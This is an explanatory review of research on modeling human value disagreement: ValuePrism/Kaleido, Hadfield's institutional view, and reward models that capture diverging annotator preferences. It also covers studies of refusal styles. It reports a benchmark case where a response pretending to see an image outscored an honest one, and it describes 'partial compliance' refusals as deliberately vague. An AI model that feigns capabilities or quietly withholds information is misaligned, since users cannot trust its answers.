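Here *v* stands for each consideration in turn, R is its relevance, and V(*v* | *a*) is its scores for supports, opposes and either. For the eight rows above, the totals are 5.37 for supports, 0.74 for opposes and 1.81 for either, so the system favours biking. But 2.98 of the 5.37 comes from the environment, which appears as a duty, a value and a right because the system checks for repeats only within each kind. A concern can therefore gain weight just because the model phrases it in several ways.

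### Tests against people's judgments

Crowdworkers compared the system's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. They preferred the standard version's lists 55.5% of the time overall and 65.1% for coverage. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, won 58.3% overall. Length explains some of this, since the standard version listed 8.2 items on average and GPT-4 listed 7.0, and a version that listed only five won 39.0%. The relevance filter also seems to help, since among versions that listed about eleven items, the one with the filter won 58.0% and the one without it won 51.9%. The win over GPT-4, a 2023 model, is modest, because two workers who saw the same pair of lists gave the same overall preference only 57% of the time.

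A system that looks for values on both sides might generate a defence of any action. To test this, the team wrote ten plainly bad actions, including genocide, and ten plainly good ones. The system listed nothing in favour of the bad actions and nothing against the good ones. The test was easier because the wording of several bad actions rules out an excuse ("Killing someone without cause"), and the team calls the evidence limited. In ordinary use the system still made odd mistakes, such as listing compassion as a reason to high-five someone because their dog had died.

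Sorensen and colleagues also expected people to disagree more about an action when its considerations conflict. They measured the conflict as entropy, which is zero when all the weight falls on one of the three labels and highest when the weight is spread evenly:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each label's share of the total. One test used MoralChoice, a dataset of 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. A single entropy cut-off sorted 81% of them correctly. The other used actions from Social Chemistry, and separated those that workers thought almost everyone would judge alike from those on which they expected less than half to agree. Accuracy there was 70%.

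These are good results for a model that had no training on disagreement, but both tests compare extremes, and the team chose the cut-offs to fit the data. Most of the Social Chemistry labels are also just one worker's guess about other people's views. Converting the totals in the biking example to shares gives an entropy of about 0.82, which is above the 0.74 cut-off for controversial actions in Social Chemistry, even though biking to work is hardly controversial. Much of that entropy comes from "either" scores, which reflect missing context as well as conflict.

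### Whose values are on the list?

The values come from GPT-4 rather than from people, which invites an obvious objection. Sorensen and colleagues answer that they never assumed GPT-4's lists were correct or representative, so they had people check them. They found they could write more precise lists themselves, but GPT-4's were broader, and hiring people to write so many entries would have cost too much. They also searched the dataset for 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found all but one. They concede that the data may still favour the values of majority groups.

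People who approve a list may not notice what it lacks. In the first check, workers could tick a box to add something missing, and they did so 0.35% of the time. The team then asked 613 other people directly whether the lists left out any of their opinions, and they said yes 30% of the time. Many of these people did not say what was missing, or gave answers that did not fit the three categories, but the gap is too large to treat the 0.35% as evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

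Later research gives more reason to be cautious about using a language model as the source. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, MacAndrew (2026) interviewed the cultural psychologist Mohammad Atari about a study in which models' answers to the World Values Survey came closest to those of Western societies. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the same survey in ten countries for *Carefully Considering Culture* and found that models often either fail to form a coherent consensus or greatly exaggerate it.

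The team also used the study of 613 people to address the concern that its annotators might not represent those left out. It recruited from marginalized groups as far as it could and asked participants whether they personally agreed with each item. Participants agreed 81% of the time, and no demographic group differed significantly from the others after the team corrected for the number of tests. But all the participants lived in the United States, and some groups were tiny, such as the three Hindus and two Muslims.

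Average agreement is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because two groups can agree with the same share of items but not the same items. Liberals agreed with 83% of the items they saw and conservatives with 80%. For "giving people things for free", however, 8 of 9 conservatives but 4 of 16 liberals agreed that people should perhaps earn what they receive. The numbers are small and this is one of the most extreme of 683 items, but such differences would not show up in the averages even if they were common.

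### From a list to a decision

A list of conflicting values does not tell anyone what to do. Sorensen and colleagues reply that they set out to model values, not to make judgments, and in their documentation they rule out using the dataset for advice or real-world decisions. For users who want a judgment, they offer the weighted sum, which lets users see how much each consideration contributed and set any weight to zero.

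The sum is more transparent than Delphi's verdicts, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to weigh conflicting values. Its weights measure relevance, not importance. For biking to work, convenience scores 0.98, almost as much as the environment, though nobody has decided that the two matter equally. The formula also treats duties like values, although the team defines duties as hard to override. And it puts every consideration on one scale, which many pluralists would say is impossible. The sum was also uneven at predicting people's verdicts. Without further training, it scored 77.9% on the ETHICS part of Delphi's data but 48.2% on the Social Chemistry part, where always giving the most common answer scores 46.7%. The list of considerations is more useful than the sum because it can show people a consideration they had overlooked and leave the weighing to them.

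### Hadfield's alternative

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who has taught law for decades, thinks it is a mistake to collect values and build them into a model at all. In a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield argues that what people judge acceptable depends on institutions, including courts, legislatures and even gossip about who left the milk out. These institutions keep changing, as the rules on masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a stored set of norms goes out of date. AI systems should instead have what Hadfield calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts and punishes. Hadfield also considers it "fundamentally undemocratic" for researchers to decide which values are good.

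ValuePrism largely fits this description of a stored set. GPT-4 generated it between May and July 2023, and the team neither plans to update it nor expects it to become obsolete. The charge of choosing the good values is less applicable, since the lists include values on both sides. But Hadfield is right that societies need a way to settle conflicts as well as a record of them. Courts and juries settle conflicts through procedures that people can accept even when they lose, and Kaleido has no comparable procedure.

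An audience member asked whether training on people's feedback could capture each person's picture of shared norms. Hadfield agreed that people have such a picture, but said they keep revising it and a model would have to do the same. Hadfield's lab is testing whether AI agents fit into a group better if they attend to what its members punish, but Hadfield reported no results in the talk.

The harder problem for Hadfield is that institutions can be unjust. One situation in ValuePrism is giving food or shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law punished people who helped others escape slavery. A system that was good at predicting punishment would advise against helping. GPT-4's list for this situation includes compassion and a duty to protect life. Hadfield accepts that terrible values and communities exist, and says improving them is a task for humans. That may be so,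 but people trying to improve an institution need reasons it does not yet accept, and a list of conflicting values can preserve those reasons.

### Disagreement within one country

Both approaches must handle disagreement within communities. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as removing one's shoes at a host's home when one would rather not. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Across 4,098 judgments, agreement was lowest when people judged situations set in their own country.

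Borah and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that people know less about other countries and fall back on a simple idea of their customs. If so, the higher agreement about foreign countries reflects ignorance more than consensus. The study is small and allowed only two answers, with no room for compromise. Still, it is evidence against treating a country as having a single answer. It also suggests that normative competence is harder to achieve, since a newcomer would have to learn where a community is divided as well as what it usually accepts.

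Borah and colleagues put the same questions to six language models, including GPT-5.4-mini. The models could match the majority's choice while misjudging how many people made it. They were also poor at recognizing which situations divided people; the highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Kaleido's lists would not fill this gap, because its scores come from GPT-4's labels rather than counts of people. In later work, Sorensen uses a language model to infer a written description of an individual's values from their past judgments. These descriptions keep more than 70% of the information in those judgments that helps predict new ones, and groups based on them predict people's answers far better than the same number of demographic groups.

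## Diverging preferences: what training should do when people disagree

Chat models mostly learn from people's preferences between responses, not from lists of values like Kaleido's. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Hwang co-wrote, examines what happens to this process when annotators disagree.

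### How votes become scores

The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

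Developers often collect several votes on a pair but keep only the majority label. The table shows the effect with invented numbers for two pairs, each with five annotators. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each recorded choice, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

| | Vote of 5–0 for A | Vote of 3–2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | A |
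| Loss on the majority label if A leads by one point | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss on all five votes if A leads by one point | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Lead that minimizes the loss on all five votes | No limit | 0.41 |

With majority labels, training pushes the scores apart equally hard for both pairs. Keeping every vote fixes this, but as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the formula can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the scores. A small gap may mean that people hardly care which response wins, or that they care a lot and are split.

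### How often annotators diverge, and why

Zhang and colleagues, with Hwang as the third of nine authors, released the individual annotations behind two datasets that had previously been available only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses and marked the better one as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team converted the score differences into preferences for 12,000 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement.

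The team counted preferences as diverging when annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging cases from each dataset to find the causes of disagreement, and drew up ten categories of causes in four classes. The table gives an example of each class. The shares overlap because a case can have several causes.

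| Class | Example prompt | How the responses differed | Share in MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server | One described itself as a server, the other imitated a command line | 20% / 22% |
| Response style | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? | One had 356 words, the other 53 | 38% / 44% (length only) |
| Refusal | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | One rejected the idea, the other listed some | 16% / 0% (safety only) |
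| Error | An algorithm for a problem in number theory | One proposed a method that finds prime numbers instead | 14% / 24% |

### Disagreement or carelessness?

Zhang and colleagues report that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and conclude that most reflect individual preferences rather than bad annotation. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite their paper as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases.

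The figures do not quite show that. The error class covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. None of the ten categories covers an annotator who clicks at random. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one. When three authors labelled another 50 cases from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

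The pattern of disagreement is better evidence that annotators were not just careless. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that MultiPref's annotators were unanimous about harmlessness for 87% of examples but took opposite sides on helpfulness for 43%. Random clicking would have caused disagreement on both questions, although harmlessness is easier to agree on when neither response is harmful. The paper also reports that 24% of HelpSteer2's responses had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but this is weaker evidence because one careless annotator can produce such a split. Carelessness is probably not the main cause of disagreement, but neither paper measures how much it contributes.

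### Clear winners for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on both datasets and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. When some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34. A language model trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for satisfying everyone.

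Language models used as judges to compare chat models have the same problem. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for pairs on which people agreed (64.6%).

The judge also favoured particular policies. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, it picked the complying response 68% of the time. For unclear prompts, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for requests for clarification. A benchmark that relies on this judge would penalize a developer for choosing a policy that some users prefer.

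### Scores with a spread

The team's alternative, the Mean-Var reward model, gives each response a normal distribution of scores, with a mean μ for its average quality and a standard deviation σ for how much people differ about it. The difference between two scores then has this distribution:

r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> ~ N(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>, σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)

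The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. In training, the team based ρ on the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual labels.

For example, suppose two responses have equal means and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that about 92% of annotators will call a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie, while 24% will significantly prefer the first response and 24% the second. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

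The team scored the models' ability to detect divided pairs on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Mean-Var scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did. A related model that predicted the whole distribution of five-point ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. On each dataset, the best score was about 0.16 higher than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's. Even so, a score of 0.615 means that, given one divided pair and one pair people agreed on, the model identifies the divided one only about 62% of the time.

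Fang and colleagues later proved that choices between two responses cannot determine both the means and the spreads, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Mean-Var's fixed cut-offs should prevent this, but they need data on how strong each preference is. For data without it, Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, showing whether it meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one. With MultiPref data, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated disagreement among people depends partly on machine ratings.

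A normal distribution also cannot represent annotators split into two groups. If half the annotators give a response 1 and half give it 5, the curve peaks at 3, which nobody chose. Wang and colleagues instead built a model that generates many possible scores without assuming the shape of their distribution. Its scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose human ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of responses that received both low and high ratings. But to train a language model, they averaged the scores into a single number, which discards the clusters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

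### Finding divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues also used their rating model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that takes its prompts from real conversations and uses a language model as judge. They measured how divisive a response was by multiplying the predicted probability of a rating of 1 by that of a rating of 5, then averaged the results over responses from five leading models.

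They read the 50 most divisive prompts and found 21 on which some models complied and others refused, and eight with unclear tasks. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21. In six of the eight unclear cases, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost in five of them. The team recommends that general benchmarks keep only prompts on which people largely agree.

Deleting the flagged prompts would make scores fairer, but some of them reveal a bad judge more than a difference in taste. One prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. A response that thanked the user for the image and tried to solve the integral scored 8, while one that said it could not view images scored 3. If neither model could open the link, the judge gave the honest answer the lower score, and deleting the prompt would hide that error.

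### How to refuse

Annotators disagree about both whether and how a model should refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Hwang co-wrote, 480 participants rated 3,840 query-response pairs. Each participant sent eight queries and was given a motive for each. Half the motives were benign and half were malicious. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use against a group.

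The study compared five strategies: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information without details the user could act on, and without stating a refusal.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Of the other four kinds of response, partial compliance did best, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. How well a response matched expectations mattered most. The user's motive had almost no effect by itself, but participants reacted more negatively to refusals of malicious requests than to refusals of benign ones.

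Motive may have had little effect partly because participants were only playing a role, and the team could not confirm that they stayed in it. All participants were also in the United States. They preferred full compliance, but user ratings cannot settle what a safe model should do, because the people a malicious user might harm do not rate the response. Partial compliance also makes the model less honest. The team describes these responses as deliberately vague, so users may not realize that something has been left out.

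Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance and that reward models often ranked it last among the refusals, so training on those rewards would make it even rarer. But the case for partial compliance is based on average ratings, which could hide a minority who strongly dislike it.

### Who decides?

Once developers know that people disagree about a pair of responses, they can drop the pair, follow the majority, or train the model to ask a question. They can also adopt a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues mention one possibility, which is to refuse whenever even one person thinks compliance is unsafe.

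Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges who must apply conflicting principles. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs in two safety datasets. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, human annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. The paper calls such choices arbitrary and likens the process to a "kangaroo court", because nobody records or reviews the reasons.

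"Arbitrary" is too strong, since the annotators' choices conflict with GPT-4o's interpretation of principles they had not been asked to apply. But the complaint about missing reasons also applies to distributional reward models, which estimate how widely people differ without recording why. Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts that issue one binding ruling and publish the dissents. They also want developers to release individual annotations and recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents.

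Better records of people's votes would not give people full control over the result, because the choice of pretrained model also affects it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. The same developer trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data, but when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the first gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the second to versions of "Love".

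Developers also need to say whose disagreement they want to represent, and how. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of 70 works, distinguishes three aims: covering the range of views people hold, following a specified perspective, and matching how common each view is in a population. Mean-Var comes closest to the third aim, but MultiPref's 189 annotators and HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 are English-speaking crowdworkers rather than a sample of the people who use chat models.

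In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) aim to make a language model follow a specified perspective. The model labels example questions as a given group might answer them, choosing labels that best predict one another, and these examples then guide its answers to new questions. On questions about national opinion, this gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for examples with human labels. But it brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia and made results for Brazil worse. The test counted each country's most common answer as correct, so a model could score perfectly while ignoring every minority view within a country.
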